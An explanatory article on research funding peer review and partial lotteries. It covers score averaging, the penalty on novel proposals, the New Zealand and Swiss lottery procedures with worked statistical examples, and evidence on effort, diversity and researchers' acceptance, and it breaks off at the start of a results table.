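A funder that uses the average picks the second proposal, even if two of the three reviewers preferred the first. Whether that is a mistake depends on why one reviewer gave a 4. That reviewer may have misunderstood the idea or been the only one to notice a fatal flaw. The difference between the averages is also too small to show which proposal is better. In the medical school experiment, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points after allowing for the proposal and the evaluator. The difference between two averages of three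 such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so three other reviewers could easily reverse a gap of 0.33.

A funder looking for breakthroughs might still prefer the first proposal. If each extra point doubles the research's value, a 9 is worth 512 units and a 4 only 16. If each reviewer is also equally likely to be right, the first proposal has an expected value of (512 + 512 + 16) / 3 = 347, compared with 213 for the second. Averaging the scores misses this difference because it gives the step from 8 to 9 the same value as the step from 4 to 5. But the calculation would be wrong if the reviewers had already accounted for the possible payoff in their scores.

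Scarce money makes a single low score more damaging because it raises the average a proposal needs to be funded. A proposal with two 9s needs only a 3 from the third reviewer to average 7, but it needs a 6 to average 8 and an 8 to reach 8.5. Competition may also change what funders want. UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, lists reluctance to take risks on unusual studies as one possible result.

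Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores and therefore lose out when funders average reviewers' scores. They asked a large sample of scientists to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of scores. The scientists typically preferred projects that divided reviewers, and specialists in the subject had a stronger preference for them. This preference weakened when budgets were tighter but did not disappear. Carson and colleagues estimate that taking this preference into account would change decisions near the funding line for 10% of projects.

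But reviewers may not disagree more about novel work. In the medical school experiment, scores for the most novel fifth of proposals varied no more than scores for the rest. Reviewers at *Cell* and the physics journals also disagreed about equally often at every level of novelty. If this is generally true, averaging cannot explain why novel proposals get lower scores. Neither study measured risk, so averaging might still disadvantage risky proposals.

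Although one low score can sink an excellent proposal, disagreement can also help a mediocre one, because a few high scores can lift its average above the funding line. Suppose two groups of proposals all deserve a 6, and the funding line is 7.5. If the average scores in one group have a standard deviation of 0.6, fewer than 1% of its proposals will reach the line. If reviewers disagree more about the other group and its standard deviation is 1.0, about 7% will.

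### Bias or a fair discount

Reviewers may be right to give novel proposals lower scores, because novel ideas may fail more often. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom that explains why unbiased reviewers might reject novel proposals but welcome novel papers. Most reviewers think a surprising idea is probably wrong, and applicants have only arguments to persuade them, whereas researchers submitting a paper have results.

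Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers think a surprising hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and an expected one a 60% chance. If true, the surprising one is worth four times as much. The proposals' expected values are 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, so reviewers prefer the expected one. Now suppose both studies are finished and each result is 36 times as likely if its hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities rise to 80% and 98%. The surprising paper is now worth 3.2 and the expected one 0.98, so the same reviewers now prefer the surprising one, even though they have no prejudice either way.

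This would explain much of the conflict between the studies, but it does not justify every discount. A funder should rate a project lower if its expected value is lower, but has much less reason to do so just because its value is uncertain. Suppose a safe project always yields 1 unit of value, while a risky one has a 10% chance of yielding 12 and otherwise yields nothing. A scientist whose career depends on one risky project has a 90% chance of producing nothing. A funder that supports 1,000 independent risky projects can expect 1,200 units, with a standard deviation of about 114, compared with 1,000 units from the same number of safe projects.

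Public funders may want to avoid having to defend a long list of failures to politicians. Some run separate programmes for bold work, such as New Zealand's grants for transformative ideas. In 2021, the NIH made 106 awards through its programmes for high-risk research, only 1.4% as many as its standard research grants.

Boudreau and colleagues offer some evidence that the penalty for novelty is not entirely fair. They argue that if novel proposals really were riskier, evaluators should have disagreed more about them, and they did not. This argument is weak, because reviewers can all agree that a project is risky. Their 2012 draft has a more useful result, which is that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty. Evaluators seem to have marked very novel proposals down mostly because they expected them to matter less. They may have been right, but the researchers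 had no later results to check this.

Azoulay and Greenblatt did look at later results, and found that among renewed grants, patents cited papers from riskier projects more often, as one would expect if panels had held risky work to too high a standard. But two of their measures of risk are based on a project's most cited or most disruptive paper. Scientists who have already produced one such paper may well produce another, so riskier projects could get more patent citations even if panels treat risk correctly.

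They also found that the penalty was larger for new investigators. In their more recent summary, Azoulay and Greenblatt say that it also tends to be larger for more novel research. They argue that funders should be most tolerant where they know least, because they can learn the most there by trying. However, a panel that knows little about an investigator also has good reason to give more weight to the results of the first grant, so the larger penalty for newcomers could reflect either excessive caution or sensible inference.

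Ayoubi and Pezzoni acknowledge that they have not shown whether the Swiss panels were justified. It seems fairly likely that reviewers give the most novel proposals lower scores, but it is unclear whether those scores are too low. To find out, a funder would have to support some proposals that reviewers had marked down, both novel and conventional, and compare the results.

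## How the New Zealand and Swiss funding lotteries work

In a partial lottery, experts screen proposals and chance decides among some of those that pass. A funder can use one if it trusts its reviewers to recognise bad proposals but doubts whether they can rank good ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC) has awarded one type of grant this way since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) began a trial in 2018 and has allowed the drawing of lots in all its funding schemes since 2021, but it leaves much less to chance than the HRC does.

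### Three forms of partial lottery

In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) classify lotteries by how many of the funding decisions are made by drawing lots. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a tie-break, in which a panel ranks the proposals as usual and the funder draws lots only if it can fund some, but not all, of a group of proposals the panel judged equally good.

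In the second form, the funder awards grants directly to the best proposals and allocates the remaining grants by lot among other good ones. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, for example, selects twelve projects by peer review and another twelve by lot, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*. In the third form, which HRC uses, every proposal that passes the review enters the draw, so even the best one may not be funded.

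Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and has money for 20, and its panel considers 40 of them good enough to fund.

| Form of lottery | Funded directly | In the draw | Grants drawn | Best proposal's chance | 40th-best proposal's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break among four proposals at the line | 18 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Direct funding for the best ten | 10 | 30 | 10 | 100% | 33% |
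| Draw among all that pass | 0 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

Feliciani and colleagues know of no funder that has drawn lots without any peer review, as Greenberg proposed in 1998. They also know of none that gives better-rated proposals in the lottery pool a higher chance of winning.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

Explorer Grants pay for early work on ideas that could change a field but lack the supporting data that HRC's other grants require. HRC thought it might be difficult or even inappropriate to score such risky proposals against one another, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). The scheme accounts for about 2% of HRC's annual spending.

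The Health Research Council of New Zealand's current rules, the *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), limit each grant to NZ$150,000 over at most two years. Applicants get three pages to explain why the idea is transformative and two to show that it is workable. They must describe their skills and facilities without naming themselves or their institution, because the assessors are not told who applied.

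HRC's staff first check that each application has the support of a host institution and follows the required format. They also withdraw applications for types of research that the round does not cover. Three members of a committee of about 12 then assess each application independently online. They do not score or rank it, but say yes or no to three criteria:

1. The research could be transformative.
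2. It is exploratory but viable.
3. It is likely to advance Māori health.

Each assessor also writes a short justification of their answer on the first criterion. An application is fundable if a majority agrees that it meets all three criteria. HRC then puts the fundable applications in random order and funds them in that order until the money runs out.

HRC's governing Council must still approve the list, and it considers government priorities and the balance of HRC's other grants. HRC tells applicants that all fundable proposals are equally likely to receive funding, but this is true only if the Council accepts the random order unchanged.

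The Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC) dropped the committee meeting from its procedure for the 2026 round. In the preceding years, an application became fundable automatically only if all three assessors agreed that it met every criterion. Some of the others went to an online meeting, where a majority could still approve them. According to the HRC's *2026 Explorer Grants* page, the online votes now decide which applications are fundable. Applicants no longer get feedback from the committee.

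Dropping the meeting keeps the three votes independent, so one persuasive assessor can no longer sway the others. However, an assessor who finds a fatal flaw cannot tell the other two about it.

In the 2026 round, researchers at the University of Auckland won seven grants worth just over NZ$1 million in total, for projects ranging from HIV prevention by pharmacists to software for locating tumours during breast surgery.

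### The assessors reject far more applications than the draw

Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at HRC, list the results of the first seven rounds, when the rules were simpler. Three assessors each gave an application a single yes or no based on two criteria, transformative potential and viability. Staff then gave each application with at least two yes votes a random number in Excel and funded the lowest numbers first.

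| Year | Applications | Rejected by assessors | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The assessors turned down 78% of the applications. From 2014 onwards, an application that passed had a 77% chance of a grant. In 2016 and 2018, New Zealand's Health Research Council (HRC) had enough money to fund every application that passed, so the draw made no difference.

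Of the 338 applications that failed, 91% failed at the assessors' stage. If the assessors disagreed as much as reviewers usually do, many of those results depended on which three people read the application. The draw replaces only the ranking that HRC would otherwise have needed to choose among the applications that passed, so it does not remove that chance from the earlier stage.

### How the voting rule sets the size of the pool

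Suppose each of three assessors says yes on a criterion with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All three say yes with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or 22%. At least two say yes with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or 65%. Majority rule therefore passes three times as many applications as unanimity.

The difference grows when an application has to meet three criteria. The last two columns of the table assume that votes on different criteria are independent too.

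| Chance of a yes | Unanimous on one criterion | Majority on one criterion | Unanimous on all three | Majority on each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 97% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 65% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 22% | 0% | 1% |

In practice, an assessor who likes an idea will often approve it on every criterion, which raises the pass rates in the last two columns. The rules are also unclear about whether the same two assessors must approve all three criteria. If they must, the 27% falls to 12%.

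The rule also affects who wins. In a hypothetical round with money for ten grants, 20 strong applications each have a 0.9 chance of a yes on each vote, and 80 middling ones each have a 0.6 chance. If HRC required unanimity on every criterion and held no meeting, about nine applications would pass, eight of them strong, and all would get grants without a draw. If it required only a majority on each criterion, about 18 strong and 22 middling applications would pass, and the draw would give more than half of the grants to middling ones.

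HRC's former procedure fell between these two cases, because the meeting let through some applications that lacked unanimous support. A majority rule has an advantage in a scheme for unusual ideas, since an application can enter the pool despite one sceptical assessor. When a funder averages scores instead, a proposal that two reviewers love and the third dislikes can lose to a safer one.

### From a fellowship trial to all Swiss schemes

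Matthias Egger, then president of the Swiss National Science Foundation's Research Council, once got an angry email from a rejected applicant who called the foundation's funding a lottery. In *Random selection for science funding*, Egger recalls forgetting the email until he read an article by Fang and Casadevall, who argued that American funding rates had become too low for ranking by peer review to make sense.

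The SNSF also had a practical reason for using a lottery. The foundation's Marco Bieri told Trentacosti (2021), in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, that panels sometimes had to choose between proposals near the funding line that they could not separate using the official criteria. Members then risked using irrelevant criteria or giving the official ones odd weights.

The Swiss National Science Foundation tested drawing lots from 2018 to 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, which pays for young researchers to spend up to two years abroad. Panels could draw lots only when they could not decide between similar proposals near the funding cutoff. Bieri and colleagues report that in the August 2019 round, panels drew lots for eight of 134 applications and funded four of them.

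They also calculated that if SNSF had skipped the meetings and relied on the reviewers' average scores, 19 applications would have gone into a draw with three reviewers and 23 with two. Averages of two or three whole-number scores on a six-point scale can take few values, so ties are common, and some reflect only the coarseness of the scale.

After the trial, SNSF allowed lots in all its schemes from 2021. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, staff write each proposal's number on a slip of paper and put the slip in an opaque capsule. The foundation films someone drawing the capsules one by one from a clear bowl. Letters to applicants mention the draw if it decided their case. A 2011 ruling of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court requires random decisions to be transparent and credible, but would also allow an electronic draw.

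### The current Swiss procedure

SNSF later replaced its various procedures with a single one, described in its *Evaluation procedure*. For most schemes, at least two outside experts review a proposal and rate it from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. At least two panel members then study the proposal and the outside reviews, and each independently recommends a rating.

The panel discusses the proposal, then every member votes electronically without seeing the other votes until all are in. This prevents members from copying each other's scores, but they have already heard each other's arguments. Panels can reject clearly weak proposals without a detailed discussion, although they should normally discuss at least half of those they receive.

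A statistical model turns the panel's votes into a ranking. According to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, the foundation now separates the scientific evaluation from the funding decision, so a committee of the Research Council, rather than the voting panel, sets the funding line based on the ranking and the budget. If the line runs through a group of proposals of the same quality, the committee may draw lots among them or fund none.

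### The model behind the ranking

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed the ranking method. They assume that the score yᵢⱼ that member j gives to proposal i has four parts:

yᵢⱼ = ȳ + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here ȳ is the average score of all proposals, and θᵢ is how much better or worse than average proposal i really is. The third part, λᵢⱼ, is the member's effect on the score. It varies around νⱼ, which is negative for a harsh member and positive for a generous one. The last part, εᵢⱼ, is random error. In the simpler model used earlier for the intraclass correlation (ICC), a reviewer's harshness was part of the error.

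Correcting for harshness matters when members miss some votes, for example because of a conflict of interest. Suppose ten members judge two equally good proposals, and one of them always scores a point lower than the rest. If that member has to sit out the vote on the first proposal, its average might be 4.3 while the second gets 4.2. The model estimates the member's harshness from their other votes and removes most of this gap.

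The method is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about how proposals vary and updates it with the votes. For each proposal, it gives a range of plausible values of θ, with a probability for each. The range is wider if there are few votes or if members disagree a lot.

From these ranges, Heyard and colleagues calculate each proposal's expected rank:

expected rank of i = 1 + sum of Pr(θᵢ ≤ θₖ) over all other proposals k

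The expected rank of proposal i is 1 plus the sum of each competitor's probability of being at least as good. A proposal that is certainly the best has an expected rank of 1. Two proposals that are certainly better than the rest but impossible to tell apart both have an expected rank of 1.5.

### A small example

Suppose ten panel members each score the same five proposals on the six-point scale that Heyard and colleagues used, and there is money for two grants. If the variance between proposals is 0.2 and the error variance is 0.3, a single score has an ICC of 0.4. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten scores then has a reliability of 0.87.

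If these variances are known and every member votes on every proposal, the best estimate of θ is 0.87 times the difference between the proposal's average and the overall average. The estimate's error has a variance of 0.2 × (1 − 0.87) = 0.026, so its standard deviation is about 0.16 points.

| Proposal | Average score | Expected rank | Middle 50% of its possible ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
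| P | 4.8 | 1.04 | 1 | Funded |
| Q | 4.3 | 2.33 | 2–3 | Draw |
| S | 4.2 | 2.67 | 2–3 | Draw |
| T | 3.7 | 3.96 | 4 | Rejected |
| U | 3.0 | 5.00 | 5 | Rejected |

The estimates for Q and S are 0.087 points apart, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.23, so S has a 35% chance of being better than Q. P has a 97% chance of being better than Q, and T has a 1% chance, so the expected rank of Q is 1 + 0.97 + 0.35 + 0.01 = 2.33.

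The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers. Here that proposal is Q, so the line is 2.33. Each proposal's rank also has a 50% credible interval, the range that contains the middle half of the probability. Proposals whose intervals include the line go into the draw. The intervals of Q and S both run from 2 to 3, so P gets the first grant and the second is drawn by lot between Q and S.

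A funder that used plain averages would have chosen Q because its score was 0.1 points higher. The draw prevents that gap from deciding the outcome, but it gives S a 50% chance of being funded even though, under the model, S has only a 35% chance of being the better proposal. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) confirms that the Swiss rule gives every proposal in the group the same chance.

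Using a 50% interval keeps the group small. In this example, a gap of 0.18 points between the averages of Q and S would be enough to avoid a draw, even though S would still have nearly a 25% chance of being better. With the 95% interval more usual in statistics, there would be a draw between them unless the gap was at least half a point. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice", made because lotteries are controversial.

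The overlap rule selects proposals for the lottery when they can't be ranked from the votes with enough confidence, and SNSF has to decide how much confidence is enough. SNSF describes lots as a way to separate proposals of exactly the same quality, but the rule can put Q and S in the same draw even though Q is probably better.

### How the rule works on real votes

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to fellowship proposals from the February 2020 call, using the votes of the five panels that had discussed them. These are the decisions it would have recommended:

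| Panel | Members | ICC | Proposals discussed | Funded directly | In the draw | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 14 | 0.33 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Social sciences | 14 | 0.40 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Biology | 26 | 0.50 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Medicine | 17 | 0.43 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 29 | 0.31 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In each of the two panels with a draw, two of the four proposals would have won. The humanities panel needed no draw, although its ICC was among the lowest. A panel needs a draw when there is no clear gap between proposals at the funding line, and there may be a clear gap even when the panel's members agree poorly.

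To test whether the method ranks proposals more accurately, the researchers simulated panels of ten members judging 50 proposals whose true order was known. Some votes were missing, as in real panels. The mean squared error of the ranks was 4.31 with plain averages and 3.72 with the version of the model described above, so the typical error fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The gain is small, and if every member votes on every proposal, this version ranks them in the same order as their averages. The model's main advantage is that it shows which differences between proposals are too small to trust.

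But the model can only measure uncertainty that is visible in the votes. Heyard and colleagues also analysed the votes of four nine-member panels on 353 project proposals from the April 2020 call, and found ICCs between 0.82 and 0.85. Independent reviewers usually have ICCs of about 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers point out that these panels voted on weak as well as strong proposals, which raises the ICC. The discussion before the vote probably raised it too.

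If discussion moves all the panel members towards the same mistaken opinion, the model counts the result as a real difference in quality, though another panel might disagree. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels judged the same proposals and agreed with a kappa of only 0.23. The credible intervals therefore show how clearly one panel separated the proposals, and are probably too narrow to include every proposal that another panel would have treated differently.

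### How often lots decide in Switzerland

SNSF first used lots for ordinary project grants in March 2021, in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. Lots affected nine of the 278 proposals (3.2%). Horizons later reported that 4.5% of project applications were decided by lot.

Draws decide a somewhat larger share of grants than of proposals. The SNSF approved 30% of project proposals in 2025, down from 36% in 2024. If 4.5% of proposals enter a draw and half of them win, as in the August 2019 fellowship round, draws select 2.25% of all proposals, or about one grant in 13 at a 30% approval rate.

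By comparison, 29% of the Australian proposals crossed the funding line in at least some redraws of the panels' scores. That figure includes proposals that rarely crossed the line, which the Swiss rule is designed to exclude. Even so, SNSF's draws probably cover only a small part of the decisions affected by chance.

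## What funding lotteries achieve and the case against them

Many advocates of lotteries want chance to decide far more grants than it does in Switzerland. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose that NIH use reviewers only to decide which applications are good enough to fund, and let a computer draw the winners. If NIH had money for 10% of applications, the draw might include the best 20 to 30%. Applications that lost would enter the next draw four months later without revision. Fang and Casadevall expect this to save money and researchers' time and, above all, to make funding fairer.

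### What a draw gives up

Fang and Casadevall argue that reviewers cannot rank the best proposals, so the system is "already in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". That overstates the randomness of peer review in general. The two NeurIPS committees, for example, agreed on about twice as many acceptances as chance would have produced. The claim is more accurate for proposals near the funding line.

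The obvious objection to a draw is that it discards any information the scores contain about quality. Fang's own reanalysis of NIH grants, in which each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, allows a rough estimate of the loss. Proposals in the top 10% have an average percentile of about 5, while those drawn at random from the top 20% average about 10. The draw would then yield about 48 fewer citations per grant (5 × 9.6), a sixth of the average of 291. The true loss may be smaller, because citation rates rose over the same period as scores improved.

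A lottery with a fixed entry threshold also creates a new cutoff. If a third of the proposals in the pool win, the weakest proposal in the pool has a one-in-three chance, while one that scored slightly lower and missed the pool has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) tests existing lottery designs on real reviews from the Swiss National Science Foundation and two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Under those designs, changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. The proposed alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes that chance rise gradually with the score, so better proposals would have better odds and a single point would matter less.

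### Effort spent on proposals that lose

A survey of leading US universities found that academics spend 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) cite this survey in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. They use a model from economics to examine how much research is lost to proposal writing and whether a lottery would help.

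In the model, each researcher has an idea of scientific value v and chooses how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. Winning may also bring a private reward v₀, such as a promotion, that does nothing for science. Each researcher chooses the proposal strength x that maximises

(v₀ + v) × chance of winning − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

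Here c(v, x) is the value of the research the applicant could have done instead of writing, and k is the share of that value the applicant gets back because writing sharpens the idea.

Suppose first that the panel ranks proposals perfectly and funds a share p of researchers. Everyone whose idea is above some cut-off value then writes an equally strong proposal and wins, and everyone else stays out. The winning proposals have to be so strong that a researcher exactly at the cut-off would gain nothing by competing. When grants are scarce, the cut-off is high, and a researcher at the cut-off would give up a lot of research to win, so everyone above it has to put in the same effort.

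Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with values of v from 0.25 to 1, where low values are common and high ones rare, a cost of x²/v, and k = 1/3. For a perfect panel, their formulas then give these results per grant:

| Share of researchers funded | Value of the funded research | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain if v₀ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
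| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

The middle columns assume that researchers get no private reward for winning a grant. When the funder awards fewer grants, it gets better projects, but the research lost to writing proposals grows faster than the projects' value. If careers also depend on winning grants, the research lost to a selective competition can be worth more than the research it funds.

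If 45% of researchers qualify for a draw and a third of those win, the funder still supports 15%. Qualifying is worth only a third as much as a certain grant, so applicants put in a third of the effort they would in a competition that funded all 45%. There are also a third as many grants, so the research lost per grant is the same as in the first row. Switching to a lottery therefore moves the funder from the second row to the first. The average project is worth 0.66 instead of 0.81, but the research lost to writing applications falls from 0.63 to 0.38 per grant.

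A weaker version of the same pattern appears when the panel makes mistakes. If reviewers struggle to tell good proposals apart, researchers have less reason to keep polishing theirs. Gross and Bergstrom also consider lotteries with several tiers, in which better proposals have better odds, and find that both the value and the waste fall between those of a competition and a simple draw.

Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their model's numbers to data, and they left out the burden of reviewing. Their central assumption is that people work less on a proposal when the prize shrinks. They point to some indirect support from Australia, where researchers spent more time on their applications after the National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of an application form in 2014. This suggests that effort depends on the value of the prize rather than the length of the form.

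A survey by New Zealand's Health Research Council provides weak evidence against the model. Of the applicants surveyed about its Explorer Grants, 75% said that knowing about the draw made no difference to the time they spent applying, 16% said they spent less and 5% said more. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because applicants still had to convince the assessors before they could enter the draw. The evidence is weak because applicants who passed the assessors from 2014 to 2019 had a 77% chance of a grant, so the draw hardly reduced the value of passing. A draw that funded only one in three might change behaviour more.

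A funder can save more time by drawing lots before anyone writes a full proposal. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German foundation that does this for projects to improve university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 5,792 eligible outlines of at most 1,500 characters and drew 500 of them by lot. The applicants whose outlines were drawn could write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 of the 461 they submitted.

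Luebber and colleagues estimate that the procedure cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.1 million a conventional competition would have cost. The second figure depends on how many applicants would have written a full proposal, which the researchers had to infer from a survey. But reviewers never considered about 91% of the eligible ideas. Only a quarter of applicants thought the lottery would select better projects than ordinary review, although they were almost evenly split on which procedure they preferred overall.

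*Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, a 2019 opinion article, raises the opposite worry, that applicants to a lottery would develop their ideas less thoroughly. Gross and Bergstrom count this same change in behaviour as a saving. A larger k would not change their result, because applicants would put more work into their proposals and the research lost per grant would stay the same. But their model assumes that the work put into a proposal does not affect the value of the funded project, so it cannot show whether less preparation would lead to worse projects.

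Lotteries can also attract more applicants, which uses up some of the time they save. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 by lottery since 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those that pass. Applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 per round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

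Some of the newcomers were strong enough to pass the threshold. About 60% of applications have passed in each round, which at 1,100 applications is about 660, more than the total number of applications before the trial. However, assessors may have become more lenient, since passing an application no longer commits the British Academy to funding it. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so about four in five applicants spent time on applications that were not funded.

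### Who applies and who wins

A draw cannot favour famous universities or fashionable topics. Liu and colleagues cite Shahar Avin, who has argued for lotteries in several papers, as saying that lotteries may be fairer and may also support more meritorious ideas. But a lottery can only help proposals that enter the draw, so it does nothing for an unconventional idea that reviewers reject at the screening stage.

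Drawing lots from a large pool can nevertheless reduce the effect of biased screening. Suppose one group's proposals are as good as everyone else's, but reviewers score them a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If 10% of the other proposals clear the funding line, only 6.3% of this group's do. If the funder lowers the line so that 40% of the other proposals enter a draw, 31% of this group's enter. The group's success rate rises from 63% to 77% of everyone else's. A tie-break among a few proposals at the funding line would leave that ratio almost unchanged.

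In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram also ask whether a lottery merely moves human bias to the decision about where to set the threshold for entry. They ran a small trial at the University of Leeds, in which six of 26 new proposals went into a draw for one remaining grant. One reviewer noticed that every proposal they passed would reduce the chances of the others, which gives reviewers a reason to be stricter with proposals they like less. The organisers had also planned to repeat the draw if it favoured an already privileged group. That might have made the result look fairer, but it would no longer have been purely random.

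At the British Academy, both applicants and winners became more diverse. The first two rows of the table give the Academy's figures from April 2025. The last row comes from Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), which reported on the first four rounds.

| Share of the total | Applications, before → after | Awards, before → after |
|---|---|---|
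| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| All non-white researchers | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% |

Most of the rise in Asian researchers' share of awards came from a rise in their share of applications. Before the trial, their share of awards was 85% of their share of applications. At that ratio, the rise in applications alone would have given them about 16% of awards, almost the 17% they received. Their share of awards was still slightly below their share of applications. Because the draw is blind, that gap must come from the screening or from luck.

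The figures for all non-white researchers suggest that the new selection procedure played a larger role, since by the same calculation applications account for only about half of the 15-point rise in awards. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Together they imply that awards to the remaining non-white groups more than doubled as a share of the total, while applications from those groups grew much less. This may be because the two sets cover different rounds or use different definitions of ethnicity.

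The change in applicants is better established. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes to separate the effect of the lottery from wider trends. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. Numbers rose in every group they examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, thinks the lottery showed people who had ruled themselves out that they had a chance. If he is right, another well-publicised reform might have had some of the same effect.

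In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation began using a lottery in its "Experiment!" scheme, which gave up to €120,000 to daring projects in science and engineering. A jury read anonymous three-page proposals, chose its favourites and decided which others were good enough for a draw. In the first round with a lottery, the foundation received 594 applications and sent 119 to the jury, which approved 17 directly, and 85 applications entered the draw.

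Women received one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, according to the foundation's summary of the evaluation (Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*). The foundation attributes the increase to the lottery favouring younger researchers, a group that includes more women. But chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Röbbecke and Simon (2023), in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, list 67 grants made before the change and 117 after it, so the shares correspond to only about 11 and 29 women.

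The German teaching foundation also reported that the share of women among its winners rose from 38% in an earlier round to 47% with the lottery. The earlier round accepted applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which may have put people with caring duties at a disadvantage. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how the lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

The evidence that lotteries lead to bolder research is mostly opinion. Shah says the Academy now funds more ideas that "go against the stream", and 84% of the Volkswagen grantees who answered a survey thought the procedure encouraged risky applications. A stronger test would compare the novelty of proposals the jury chose with that of proposals drawn by lot in the same round.

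### Whether researchers and the public accept lots

The New Zealand survey is the best-known evidence that researchers accept lotteries. The Health Research Council contacted 325 applicants and 126 replied. Of these, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported one for other types of grant, and 37% were against it.

Winners were more likely to reply and also more likely to approve of the lottery. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, 78% of the winners who replied were in favour, compared with 44% of those the assessors had rejected. Weighting the answers by the number of applicants in each group reduces support from 55% to about 50%. But among the 2019 applicants who replied, who did not yet know whether they had won, 74% were in favour. Respondents' support often depended on the screening, and ten suggested funding outstanding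 proposals directly and drawing lots only for the rest.

The Volkswagen survey has a similar problem, because Röbbecke and Simon did not ask rejected applicants. They got replies from 123 of 165 grantees. At Leeds, where unsuccessful applicants could also answer, three of 12 applicants said the element of chance had put them off, though they had still applied.

In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) blames the slow spread of lotteries on agency staff and politicians, who find them unpalatable. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide. Ulrike Bischler of the Volkswagen Foundation reported in DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) that the foundation received no complaints from applicants. However, it is a private funder with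 a strong reputation, and Simon credits that reputation for the fact that universities did not look down on grants awarded by lottery. A public agency would have to justify a lottery to taxpayers, and these surveys covered only researchers.

*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* says that large research groups may also suffer more than others from gaps in funding. But Fang and Casadevall argue that lotteries would make budgets easier to forecast, because a university could count how many of its researchers had qualified. That works for a university with a hundred qualifying proposals but not for a laboratory with one. If each draw funds a third of the pool, the laboratory has a 30% chance of losing three draws in a row, which in their scheme would mean about a year without the grant.

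### Measuring what a grant does

The effect of grants is hard to measure when panels choose the winners, because the winners were probably stronger researchers to begin with. Economists sometimes compare applicants just above and just below a funding line, but that shows only what a grant does for borderline applicants. A lottery chooses winners at random, so any later difference between winners and losers that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of the funding. This comparison covers everyone in the pool.

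Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's lottery to compare researchers who won funding with those who did not. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, all of whom had passed the assessors.

| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
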